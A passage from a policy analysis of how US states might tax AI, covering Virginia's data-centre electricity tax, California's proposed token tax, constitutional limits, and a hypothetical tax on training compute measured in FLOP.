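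The argument also assumes that the state taxes the final product. Many states charge no sales tax on online software, so if they also exempt servers, they may collect no sales tax at any stage from chip production to chatbot use. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, Ramzanali (2026) counts the sales-tax exemptions among the tax preferences that help fund the AI boom.

The dispute over the word "subsidy" matters less for a state that wants to slow frontier AI. Such a state wants computing to be more expensive than it would be under a neutral tax system, just as a tobacco tax deliberately makes tobacco more expensive. Michel's argument then shows how the policy reduces efficiency, and the state has to decide whether slower growth is worth that loss.

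### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia has the most data centres of any state and came close to ending its tax exemption for them. In early 2026 its Senate voted to end it, with 21 Democrats and seven Republicans in favour, the Associated Press reported. House Democrats wanted to keep the exemption, and Governor Abigail Spanberger's office was wary of breaking the state's commitments to companies that had already invested. The dispute held up the state budget until 22 June, when both chambers passed a compromise that kept the exemption and added a tax on data centres' electricity.

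The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), an item in the budget bill, taxes the "data center operator", meaning anyone who owns, operates or occupies a data centre. When several companies qualify, the one responsible for the electricity account pays. On a campus where a cloud operator holds the account and an AI developer rents the servers, the cloud operator owes the tax, and the developer bears it only if the cloud operator passes it on under their contract. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, expects that operators may have to review their contracts and how they meter individual tenants.

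The tax is 1.1 cents ($0.011) per kilowatt-hour on all the electricity a data centre uses, with no free allowance. Robinson gives the rate as $0.11, which is ten times too high. The tax covers data centres equipped for at least one megawatt of power and cooling, a thousandth of the reference campus, and its definition of a data centre does not mention AI. Facilities that mainly provide internet access or telecommunications are exempt.

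The tax also applies to electricity that companies generate themselves, as some developers do by installing gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection. Companies that generate their own power report their consumption to the state's environmental agency every quarter and pay the tax every month. For everyone else, the electricity supplier adds the tax to the bill as a separate line. The State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities, collects the money.

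The tax runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2028, with the first collection due in September 2026. The state expects it to raise $600 million a year, or $1.2 billion in all (Andrews, 2026, *Senate, House pass $600M/year electricity consumption tax*). The money goes into the general fund, which pays for ordinary state spending, and the budget item reserves none of it for AI oversight or research.

That $600 million is also the most the state can keep in a year. If the tax brings in more, the commission deducts its administrative costs from the excess and returns the rest to the operators the next fiscal year, in proportion to what each paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, Virginia's data centres would have to use about 54.5 million megawatt-hours a year to reach the cap. WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia’s data centers use* (2026) reports a Harvard study's finding that the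 state's 142 largest facilities used 21.4 million in the year to April 2025, which would have yielded only $235 million. The study left out smaller data centres, and the industry has grown since, but the forecast still looks ambitious for the first year.

If consumption does pass the cap, the tax stops discouraging growth across the industry as a whole. Ignoring administrative costs, an operator that uses q kilowatt-hours out of a state total of Q then pays, after the refund:

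$600 million × q ÷ Q.

If consumption reaches 109 million megawatt-hours, twice the level at which the cap applies, the net rate falls to 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour and the industry still pays $600 million. A single operator pays more when it uses more, but its growth also lowers the net rate on everything it already uses. If it accounts for a third of the state's consumption, each additional kilowatt-hour adds only two-thirds of the net rate to what it pays.

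Uptime Institute reports that Virginia's governor has called the state's electricity tax the first statewide US tax on data-centre energy consumption. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as a tax, since Minnesota imposed a fee on large data centres' electricity use in 2025. In Europe, Sweden and Norway have ended reduced electricity tax rates for data centres.

### Both taxes on the reference campus

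The reference campus uses 7.0 million megawatt-hours a year, so each 0.1 cent of tax per kilowatt-hour raises $7 million a year. Virginia's rate would raise $77 million a year before any refund, adding 13% to the campus's electricity bill but only 0.9% to its annual cost of $8.5 billion. Eight such campuses alone would reach the state's cap.

A 6% sales tax raises $600 million for every $10 billion of equipment. The campus has $30 billion of computing hardware, so its owner would pay $1.8 billion at the start, and the same again each time it replaced all the hardware at the same price.

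| | 6% sales tax on computing hardware | Virginia's electricity tax |
|---|---|---|
| What the state taxes | $30 billion of hardware, then replacements | 7.0 million megawatt-hours a year |
| Yearly average, with replacement every five years | $360 million | $77 million |
| Share of the campus's annual cost | 4.2% | 0.9% |

An electricity tax would need a rate of about 5.1 cents per kilowatt-hour to raise as much as the sales tax. The tax break Virginia kept is therefore worth more than the tax it introduced. Statewide, Virginia gives up about $1.6 billion a year in sales tax and hopes to collect $600 million from the electricity tax.

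### Evidence on relocation

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, told Virginia that ending the state's tax exemption would "effectively halt investment". WBAA's *Indiana is offering millions in data center tax breaks* (2026) reports that developers told Indiana officials that large data centres would probably never come without an exemption. Companies have an obvious interest in saying this, but Indiana's history gives it some support, since the state had no data centres of the largest class before it introduced its exemption in 2019. However, the AI boom began soon afterwards and would probably have brought some anyway.

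The accounting firm EY compared taxes on data centres in 15 states at the end of 2025, after incentives. Ohio had the lowest effective rate, 1.2%, and California the highest, 16.9%. Ohio has become one of the leading destinations for data centres, which is consistent with taxes influencing where companies build, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of taxes from that of land prices or available power.

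Estimates of how much data-centre activity depends on tax exemptions have fallen. JLARC used to assume that 90 to 100% of the activity in Virginia depended on the state's exemption, but in November 2026 it reduced this to about 50% after a statistical analysis of exemptions across the country (Heckt, *JLARC*). In 2022, University of Georgia researchers attributed 90% of their state's data-centre activity to its exemption. They now think that 70% of the data centres would have come without it, and said that the earlier study had lacked some necessary data (Washington Examiner, *30% of Georgia’s data centers traced to 2018 tax break*).

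The revision changes the case for Virginia's exemption. The taxation department estimated that investments made in 2024 and 2025 would bring in $5.35 billion of state and local tax over five years, against $3.23 billion lost through the exemption, a net gain of $2.11 billion. Assuming that only 10% of the investment would have come without the exemption, it calculated that Virginia would otherwise have received just $858 million. With JLARC's 50%, the same method gives:

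0.50 × ($5.35 billion + $3.23 billion) ≈ $4.29 billion.

Virginia and its localities would then have been about $2.2 billion better off without the exemption. The exemption breaks even if about a quarter of the investment would have come without it. This is a rough calculation, and the department warns that five years may be too short because the buildings last longer. But it shows how much the official defence of the exemption depends on the share of investment that would have come anyway, which is uncertain.

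Repealing the exemption could help the state treasury but hurt the counties where the data centres are. JLARC found that the exemption returns 22 cents in state revenue, not counting local taxes, for each dollar it costs. Loudoun County alone reported $1.2 billion in property tax revenue from data centres, 39% of its budget.

Virginia's legislators disagree about how much repealing the exemption would slow data-centre development. Senator Richard Stuart, a Republican, was sceptical of the industry's warnings and said that repeal would not slow construction "one iota". After the November audit, Senator Louise Lucas, the Democrat who led the campaign for repeal, noted that JLARC itself estimated that half of the activity would stay. At a meeting in October, Delegate Joe McNamara worried about a drastic slowdown, while Delegate Vivian Watts argued that restrictions in other states had given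 Virginia "leverage we never had before" (WVTF's *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting* (2026)).

Watts has a point, because the tax incentive to relocate depends on the difference in tax between states, and that difference shrinks as more of them withdraw their exemptions. Ellen Miller, JLARC's chief economic development analyst, told lawmakers that power, other infrastructure and community acceptance now influence location more than the exemption does. However, Indiana, West Virginia and Wyoming still offer favourable terms, and advisers to the industry expect some projects to go there.

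The two taxes might have different effects partly because moving a project delays its profits. Suppose again that the reference campus earns $1.7 billion a year above its costs. Virginia's electricity tax would take $154 million over its two years, about five weeks of that profit, so a developer should stay and pay the tax if moving would cause a longer delay. The initial sales tax of $1.8 billion equals almost 13 months of profit, so a developer might accept a long delay to avoid it.

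A data centre that is already running is the safest to tax because it can't easily move, but it is also the most likely to have a contract that protects its exemption. Ohio signed agreements with Amazon, Meta and Google that last for decades, and Representative Tristan Rader wants to renegotiate them. If a state honours such contracts, repealing the exemption affects only new projects, which can still go elsewhere. An electricity tax is one way to avoid this problem, because a state can levy it on an existing campus while leaving the sales-tax exemption in place.

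None of these estimates shows how much a tax would reduce total compute. If half of Virginia's planned construction depended on the exemption and that half moved to Indiana, Virginia would lose the investment with almost no loss to frontier developers.

### Frontier training and other computing

Neither tax distinguishes frontier training from other computing. The electricity tax on a kilowatt-hour is the same whether a server trains a model, answers a customer, streams a film or processes a bank's payments. It also applies to research on how to control advanced models. If AI accounts for about a quarter of data-centre work, as Purser estimated for 2025, most of an electricity tax could fall on companies that have nothing to do with frontier models. A sales tax falls more heavily on AI because AI servers are so expensive, but it still can't separate training from inference.

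If a training run on the reference campus passed the 10²⁶-operation threshold in two days, as one on Colossus 2 could, Virginia's electricity tax for those two days would be about $420,000, far too little to affect a large frontier developer's decision to train.

Both taxes also weaken as chips improve. If a new chip does twice as many operations for the same price and power, the tax per FLOP halves, and a developer can double its training run without paying more. An electricity tax encourages this by rewarding efficient hardware, which helps the grid but does not limit compute.

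A state could restrict either tax to very large sites, which would spare most ordinary businesses. But the tax would still charge a gigawatt campus that serves office software as much as one that trains frontier models. Taxes like these mainly raise money. They produce safety knowledge only if the legislature spends the revenue on it, and they give the public no say over what developers train or release.

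### Other things a state could tax

Ramzanali's October 2026 paper lists 34 ways to tax AI at the local, state or federal level. It does not recommend one over the others, and it notes that the legal authority for some is contested. The tax base, or what each tax applies to, varies widely.

| Group | Number of options | Who pays | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 10 | Operators, owners, investors and cloud providers | Sales tax, electricity tax, emissions tax, water fee |
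| Chips | 2 | Data-centre operators, chip importers and exporters | Computer equipment tax, chip tariff |
| Data | 3 | AI developers, platforms and data brokers | Data tax, data broker tax |
| AI companies and products | 10 | AI companies and business users | Revenue tax, token tax, public ownership |
| Automation | 4 | Employers | Robot tax, layoff tax |
| General tax reforms | 5 | Businesses, investors, wealthy individuals and heirs | Value-added tax, wealth tax |

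States clearly cannot impose some of these, such as a tariff on imported chips. Others are variations on taxes that states already use. California's Senate has considered taxing the natural gas that data centres of 20 megawatts or more burn to make electricity. The tax would apply to a campus with its own turbines but not to one that buys power from the grid.

A tax on profits would miss some of the most important companies for now. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on revenue, equipment or electricity can apply before they make a profit.

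The tax base also determines how easily a company can avoid the tax by moving. Taxes on servers, water and electricity depend on where the data centre is. A sales tax on digital services can depend on where the customer is, so a developer could not avoid it by building in Indiana. A token tax, which California campaigners have proposed, could work either way, depending on whether the state counts the tokens its data centres produce or those its residents buy.

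However, a customer-based tax would fall on finished products, and a developer can train a model for months before selling access to it. None of the 34 options is named as a tax on training compute, which would apply most directly to the growth of frontier models.

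## California's proposed tax on tokens

Tom Steyer, a billionaire climate campaigner and former hedge-fund manager, proposed a tax on tokens when he ran for governor of California in 2026. Tokens are the unit in which AI companies charge for their models. Unlike a tax on electricity or servers, a token tax would mostly spare film streaming and bank payments.

### Steyer's two plans

Steyer's campaign first described the tax in March, in *Tom's AI Plan* (2026). He planned to hold a public vote on creating a Golden State Sovereign Wealth Fund, financed by a tax on the tokens that businesses use. The plan credits the idea of the tax to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the idea of a fund to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The campaign's *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* (2026), released in May, describes the tax as "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data processed by Big Tech", but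 neither plan gives a rate.

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns. Most invest their money and spend part of the returns, but Steyer's would also have had large immediate expenses. The March plan promised Californians dividends, training and job opportunities. The May plan doesn't mention dividends, and reserves part of the tax for a programme to give every Californian affected by AI a well-paid job. Steyer seems to have kept the dividends, since *Tom Steyer Is Prepared to Take On the AI Billionaires*, an interview in The Nation from just before the June primary, quotes his campaign as still promising them.

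The plans are also unclear about who would owe the tax. In March, it seemed that businesses using AI would pay, and Politico read it that way in an article the campaign reprinted in *Steyer Unveils AI Plan to Lead the Future, Protect Working Families*. In May, the company running the model would pay instead. Steyer told The Nation that he wanted "a token fee, for every calculation done by artificial intelligence", which taken literally would be a tax on FLOP.

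Steyer spent $216 million of his own money but did not finish in the top two in the 2 June primary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Tom Steyer’s $216-million gubernatorial bid failed* (2026). Political strategists blamed excessive advertising and doubts about a billionaire who wanted to tax the rich, so his defeat is weak evidence of how voters view the token tax. A poll that Ramzanali cites found that 64% of voters in presidential battleground states support new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

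Xavier Becerra, whom Steyer endorsed after the primary, won the election in November. Steyer's campaign had earlier complained in *Tom Steyer Unveils “A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era” Plan* that Becerra had "no plan to tax AI companies". Becerra has since said that "everything should be on the table" in tax policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California’s contemplative governor-elect still mulling over how to lower prices, provide healthcare* (2026). *Xavier Becerra is California’s next governor* (Kuang, 2026) lists the taxes Becerra has discussed, which do not include a token tax. But he is considering charging drivers per mile, so he has no general objection to taxing use.

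### How much is a fraction of a cent?

A tax of a fraction of a cent per token could have very different effects depending on the fraction. A hundredth of a cent would make most commercial AI unaffordable, while a hundred-thousandth of a cent would barely change the price of an expensive model. As an example of an expensive model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a list price of $25 per million output tokens at its release in November 2025. OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5 model, GPT-5 nano, launched in August 2025 at 40 cents per million. Developers often change their prices.

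| Tax per token | Tax per million tokens | As a share of a $25 price | As a share of a 40-cent price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of a cent | $100 | 400% | 25,000% |
| 1/1,000 of a cent | $10 | 40% | 2,500% |
| 1/10,000 of a cent | $1 | 4% | 250% |
| 1/20,000 of a cent | $0.50 | 2% | 125% |
| 1/100,000 of a cent | $0.10 | 0.4% | 25% |

The fourth row is the upper limit of a federal tax that Mark Cuban, a technology investor, has proposed. Head Topics' *Collecting a Tax on AI Tokens to Manage Rapidly Growing AI Infrastructure* reports that he wants to charge less than 50 cents per million tokens. The article's opening mistakenly gives the rate as less than 50 cents per token, which is a million times too high.

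A flat charge per token raises the price of cheap models by the largest percentage. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would more than double the price of GPT-5 nano's output but add 2% to Opus 4.5's. This would work against a state's effort to slow frontier AI, because it gives customers a reason to replace a small model with a large one that might need fewer tokens for the same job.

Cuban expects his tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first. At 50 cents per million tokens, that implies 20 quadrillion taxed tokens a year, or more if the rate is lower. If California accounted for a tenth of them, or 2 quadrillion, and the tax didn't reduce use, a charge of $1 per million would raise $2 billion a year. That would give each of California's roughly 40 million people $50, or pay for 25,000 jobs at $80,000 each. Steyer's campaign promised hundreds of thousands of jobs. To pay the full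 cost of 200,000 of them at the same salary, California would have to charge $8 per million tokens, about a third of the price of Opus 4.5's output and 20 times the price of GPT-5 nano's. Use would fall sharply at that rate, and so would revenue.

### What a statute would have to count

Each request to a model involves input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Many models also work through the request in reasoning tokens, which users don't see but developers usually bill as output. Suppose a user submits a 10,000-token document, and the model writes 8,000 reasoning tokens and a 2,000-token summary. At $1 per million tokens, the tax is 0.2 cents if the state counts only visible output, 1.2 cents if it adds input and 2 cents if it counts all three.

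The difference is larger for agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. An agent typically rereads the record of its work at each step. If it adds 2,000 tokens per step for 50 steps, the final record is 100,000 tokens long, but over the whole task the model has read:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens.

Developers can store and reuse much of the computation from earlier steps, and they often charge less for these "cached" tokens. If a statute taxed every token processed at the full rate, including cached ones, the tax on this task would be about 25 times higher than if the state counted each token once.

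Companies also divide text into tokens differently, because each developer can design its own tokeniser, the program that splits the text. When Meta replaced the tokeniser in its Llama models in 2024, it said the new one produced up to 15% fewer tokens for the same text. A flat tax per token would reward a company for making its tokens longer, even if it did the same amount of computing. It would also charge more for the same sentence in many languages other than English, which tokenisers tend to split into smaller pieces. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, the president of the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, asked, "How do you actually identify one token". A state could avoid some of the manipulation by counting characters or bytes of text, but it would need separate rules for images,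 sound and video.

Whether to tax free use is a policy choice more than a technical one. If the tax covers free use, a developer pays tax on users who bring in no revenue and may limit its free service. If the tax exempts it, a company that earns its money from advertising could answer billions of questions without paying the tax.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to tax. A company that runs one on its own servers buys no tokens, so no seller counts them. Cuban would exempt open-source models and models that people run on their own machines, according to Cryptonewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. The exemption would spare researchers and hobbyists, but it would also give a bank with a large AI bill a reason to avoid the tax by installing an open model.

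The statute must also define which tokens count as Californian. A law firm in Los Angeles might use a model from a San Francisco developer on servers in Oregon. A tax based on the server's location would miss this use, and developers could avoid it by moving their servers. A tax based on the seller's location would cover the San Francisco developer's sales worldwide, giving it a strong reason to move its headquarters. A tax based on the user's location is the hardest to escape, but a multinational company may buy AI through one account for offices in twenty states. The seller would know the billing address but not necessarily where each employee works.

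### A percentage instead of a fixed charge

A bill in Congress avoids several of these problems by taxing the value of tokens instead of their number. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), H.R. 10044, on 6 August with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. It would tax large AI companies to fund jobs in fields such as housing, infrastructure and child care. A company would owe the higher of 2% of the value of its tokens and 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliated companies (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%.

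For a company that sells all its tokens at market value, 3% of revenue is more than 2% of token value, so the token calculation wouldn't affect its tax. The calculation matters only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue, for example because the company gives many away. A company with $10 billion in AI revenue that processed tokens worth $20 billion would owe $400 million instead of $300 million. The token tax is therefore mainly a safeguard against free or underpriced use, though the tax authorities would have to estimate what a free token is worth.

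A company that deploys an open-weight model would pay the tax, but only if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). This closes part of the gap in Cuban's proposal, but an auditor would have to decide why a company adopted a model. The company and the auditor could also disagree about whether doubling sales without hiring anyone new counts as reducing workforce costs.

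*AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, says the tax would exclude some research and nonprofit uses and would apply to transactions starting a year after enactment. The bill is with two House committees and, like the Sanders moratorium bill, will lapse in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, so a new version would have better prospects in Congress, but it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

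### Who would bear the tax

The May plan puts the token tax under the heading "Making Big Tech Pay", but the company that sends the money to the state can raise its prices. In a competitive market, the buyers' share of a small tax is approximately:

S ÷ (S + D),

where S is the percentage by which sellers change the quantity they offer when the price changes by 1%, and D is the equivalent for buyers. If both are 1, each side bears half. If S is 9 and D is 1, buyers bear 90%.

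A state tax based on the user's location probably resembles the second case. A developer that earns less from Californians can sell the same computing power elsewhere, so S is high for California alone, and Californian customers would pay most of the tax. If developers kept one national price, customers in other states might bear some of it. Californians might also pay less if competition from an untaxed open model kept developers from raising prices. A nationwide tax would fall more on developers, especially while compute is scarce, because they would have fewer untaxed customers to sell to.

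The effect on the reference campus depends on how its owner uses it. Suppose again that the campus earns $10.2 billion a year, 20% more than its annual cost, by selling tokens at an average of $5 per million. It sells about 2 quadrillion tokens a year. A tax of $1 per million tokens would cost about $2 billion, more than the campus's annual profit of $1.7 billion, unless the developer raised its prices. A tax of 3% of revenue would cost $306 million. If the developer used the campus only for training, it would sell no tokens and owe nothing under a tax on sales.

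Steyer's phrase "every unit of data processed" could cover training, since a model processes text while it learns, but the charge would be small. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on roughly 15 trillion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, the tax would have been $15 million, less than 1% of what the reference campus would owe for a year of serving customers. The number of tokens also does not measure the computing involved, because a larger model performs more operations on each one. A tax that included computing power would reach training more directly. Puresource News, a news aggregator, reports that Casar earlier wanted to tax both tokens and the computing power used to train and run models, so that companies could not manipulate their token counts.

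As it stands, a token tax would slow frontier development mainly by reducing developers' budgets for it. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a tenth of it from California, a 3% state tax would cost at most $150 million. That is under 2% of the annual cost of one reference campus, and investors who expect much larger profits later would probably lend the developer that amount. A tax high enough to slow development substantially would do so by driving away customers, which would also eliminate most of the revenue that the fund needs.

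The fund would not give the public much influence either, because a token tax produces cash, and Californians would gain no vote in a developer's decisions unless the fund used that cash to buy shares. Yet Steyer said of AI that "we absolutely need to own part of it", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Neither plan sets aside any of the money for safety research, though the March plan separately promised independent safety tests before companies release their models.

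### Economists for and against

The main economic argument for a token tax is that governments depend heavily on taxing work. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to research by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, cited by Ramzanali. If AI moves income from wages to profits, revenue will fall because profits are taxed more lightly. Osmonbekov quotes Bill Gates, who supports taxes on tokens and robots, as arguing that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Amodei called a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models a "reasonable solution", although it would be against his economic interest.

 

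Casar also argues that a token tax works "even if employers fire workers before AI companies show a profit", according to Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*. A tax on profits would not work in that case. Revenue from a token tax would also rise with the use of AI, and would presumably be lower if the predicted job losses never came.

*Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, by Leddy, reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings expect a tax specifically on AI to slow adoption without raising enough to deal with the national debt. They prefer a broad reform of how the government taxes capital. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, also favours wider reform, particularly of capital gains. These economists accept that AI may shift income towards capital, but think tokens are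 the wrong thing to tax.

Their objection applies especially to Steyer's version, because he wanted to tax business use. Tokens are a business input, like servers, so the case against taxing inputs covers them too. The tax would also discourage useful AI, such as a hospital's translation service, as much as AI that replaces workers. If the aim is to pay for public services, a tax on profits or capital gains does less of this damage. Casar's point about timing is still a good one while the leading developers are losing money.

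### The four-part test for state taxes

A state token tax would have to satisfy the dormant Commerce Clause. In *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a state may tax interstate business if the tax meets four conditions:

1. The activity has a substantial connection with the state.
2. The state taxes only its fair share of the activity.
3. The tax does not discriminate against interstate commerce.
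4. The tax fairly relates to what the state provides.

A tax on a large developer would easily meet the first condition. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the court ruled that a state can require a seller to collect sales tax even if the seller has no building or staff there. South Dakota's law applied to sellers with more than $100,000 of sales or 200 transactions a year in the state. Any frontier developer selling commercially in California would far exceed those thresholds.

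A carelessly drafted tax could fail the requirement of fair apportionment. Courts ask what would happen if every state passed the same law. Suppose California taxed a token if either the server or the user was in the state, and Oregon did the same. Both states would tax a token that an Oregon server produced for a user in California, but only California would tax one that stayed within its borders. The law would fail the test unless it gave a credit for tax paid elsewhere.

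The court upheld a similar arrangement in *Goldberg v. Sweet* (1989). Illinois taxed interstate telephone calls that began or ended in the state and were charged to an Illinois address, and it gave a credit to anyone who had paid another state's tax on the same call. A token tax based on the customer's address, with such a credit, would have a good chance of being upheld.

A user-based tax would also probably meet the third condition if it charged Californian and outside developers at the same rate. A tax that exempted tokens from Californian servers would almost certainly fail it. The fourth condition is lenient. In *Commonwealth Edison v. Montana* (1981), the court upheld a coal tax of up to 30% without requiring Montana to show that the revenue matched the cost of its services.

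### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

The greater danger for California is the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal statute that Congress passed in 1998 and made permanent in 2016. It forbids states to impose discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce, which it defines broadly enough to include free internet services. A tax is discriminatory if, among other things, the state does not generally charge it at the same rate on similar goods, services or information that people obtain by other means.

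California's sales tax has traditionally covered goods but not professional services. If the state taxed the translation of a contract by an online model but not by a human translator, a developer could argue that the Act forbids this. The state might reply that the two services are not similar, or that it is taxing the running of a model rather than a sale over the internet. The second reply would be more convincing if the tax also covered companies that run models on their own machines. Cuban proposes exempting those companies, which would make the tax easier to administer but would weaken this defence.

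Companies have already challenged Maryland's tax on digital advertising under the Internet Tax Freedom Act. The tax took effect in 2022 and charges large companies 2.5% to 10% of their revenue from digital advertisements in the state, depending on their worldwide revenue. Maryland imposed no equivalent tax on newspaper or billboard advertisements. In October 2022 a county judge ruled that the tax violated both the Act and the Constitution. The state's highest court set that ruling aside in May 2023 because the companies had not first used the state's procedure for tax disputes. It did not decide whether the tax was lawful.

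Industry groups had more success in federal court against a related rule that barred companies from passing the tax on to customers as a separate charge on their bills. In August 2025 a federal appeals court held that the rule violated freedom of speech. A California rule that hid a token tax from customers, in the hope that developers would absorb it, would face the same objection.

A token tax would be somewhat easier to defend than Maryland's tax on online advertising, because a language model is less obviously similar to a translator than an online advertisement is to a newspaper one. But California could avoid much of the dispute by extending its ordinary sales tax to digital products, as Utah did from 1 July 2026, according to Accounting Today. That would tax far more than AI. With a token tax, California might collect money for years before a court decided whether the state had to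 refund it, so paying the revenue out as dividends would be risky.

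## A tax on training compute

A tax on training compute would charge developers for the operations they use to build a model, whether or not anyone buys access to it. A token tax, by contrast, charges developers for selling AI and barely affects the training of new models.

### A model statute

No state or federal bill appears to charge developers by the FLOP. The closest is Casar's token bill in Congress. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044)* (2026) lists developers of foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt) among the companies the bill covers. But what they owe depends on their tokens and revenue.

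Researchers have discussed a FLOP tax without drafting one. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, mention it as an option but prefer tradable permits. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, support a token tax and call a FLOP tax one of the most serious alternatives. The most specific suggestion comes from the blogger thezvi in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model. He wanted the tax on a training run to rise faster than the run's size, because he thinks the largest runs are the most dangerous.

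The model statute below is hypothetical, and deliberately simple:

1. A developer owes $1 for every 10¹⁸ FLOP of training that it carries out in the state, if the whole run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. The whole run includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the production of training data, wherever they take place.
3. The developer that directs the training owes the tax, even if another company owns the chips.
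4. The owner of the chips must keep records of their use and show them to the tax agency.

The threshold is the same as in the California, New York and Illinois transparency laws, so developers already have to know whether they have crossed it. The third clause avoids a weakness of Virginia's electricity tax, which developers pay only if the data-centre operator passes it on.

Opponents have their own model statute, *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for conservative state legislators. The act defines a tax as discriminatory if it singles out AI computing power for treatment that comparable technology sectors don't receive. A state that adopted the act would have to amend it before taxing training by the FLOP.

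### What the rate should be

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing activities that harm people who have no part in them, such as running a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Economists call such a harm an externality. The right tax equals the harm done by one more unit of the activity. The factory then produces more only when its gain from doing so exceeds the harm.

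The relevant harm from AI training is mostly a risk. If a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, its expected harm is $500 million. If expected harm rises in proportion to compute, the correct tax rate is $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the rate in the model statute. But nobody knows the probability to within a factor of ten. At 1 in 20,000 the rate should be 10 cents, and at 1 in 200 it should be $10.

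Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, accept that corrective taxes often require information that governments don't have. They suggest that a government can set the rate below its best estimate of the harm, which limits the damage from a mistake and still raises money. For the risks of very large models, they lean towards taxes on unusually high profits. Such taxes are easier to define but give a developer no reason to train a smaller model.

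Some economists doubt that the rate should be above zero. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, points out that compute may also benefit third parties. The industry learns from each generation of chips how to make the next one more cheaply, and better models enable inventions that their developers never profit from. On Pigou's reasoning, that would justify a subsidy. Albrecht doesn't propose one, because he distrusts arguments that invoke an externality to justify a policy the author already wants. His main objection is the familiar one against taxing business inputs. He supports it with Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's result that a government should tax final products, not the inputs used to make them.

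That result is about how to raise revenue with the least damage, and it assumes that production harms no third party. If training a frontier model does endanger third parties, the case for a corrective tax still holds. Lost growth is a more serious objection. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from a technology-policy think tank, notes that the Congressional Budget Office expects American labour productivity to grow by only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with more than 3% in many years of the 1960s. If better AI models could close part of that gap, delaying them by a year would mean losing a lot of economic output. A training tax would at least leave people free to use existing models.

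### A tax or a cap

A state could also cap training directly. A tax fixes the price and lets developers decide how much to train, while a cap fixes the amount. The two could give the same result if the state knew exactly what compute was worth to developers. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which does better when the state doesn't know this.

Suppose that as developers use more compute, the value to them of an extra unit falls at rate c and the harm from an extra unit rises at rate h. The state sets a tax or a cap at the level that looks best, but an extra unit turns out to be worth θ more to developers than the state expected.

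Under the cap nothing changes. Under the tax, developers increase their compute by θ ÷ c. Beyond what they pay in tax, this gives them a gain of θ² ÷ 2c. It also causes harm that the tax doesn't cover, equal to hθ² ÷ 2c². The advantage of the tax over the cap is the difference:

θ² × (c − h) ÷ 2c².

The tax is better if c is larger than h, and the cap is better if h is larger. So a state should choose a cap when a little extra compute would do much more harm than the same amount before it.

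The choice between a tax and a cap therefore depends on whether harm rises steadily with compute or jumps. If each additional FLOP adds about the same risk, h is close to zero and a tax is better. Suppose instead that models trained on less than 10²⁷ FLOP are manageable, but any model trained on more can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Near that threshold, h is enormous. A developer with unexpectedly good prospects would pay the tax and exceed the threshold, so the state should use a cap.

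Nobody knows where such a line is, which changes the answer. Suppose it could lie anywhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP, with the same probability for each doubling. Then each doubling of a run's size adds a 15% chance of crossing it, and the expected harm doesn't jump at any particular size. By Weitzman's rule, a tax would do at least as well as a cap. But if crossing the line costs $1 trillion, going from 2.5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP causes an expected $150 billion of harm, or $600 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nobody would train at that price, so the tax would work as a ban. A state that takes this risk seriously should spend less time choosing between a tax and a cap and more time finding out where the line is.

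Albrecht describes a ban on data centres as an extreme tax on the stock of compute. In Weitzman's terms, a moratorium is a cap on buildings. A cap is most useful when there is a dangerous threshold, but a moratorium doesn't stop a developer from crossing one with the chips it already has. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues against building AI with superhuman abilities, instead proposes capping each training run at 10²⁷ FLOP and requiring registration of any run above 10²⁵ FLOP.

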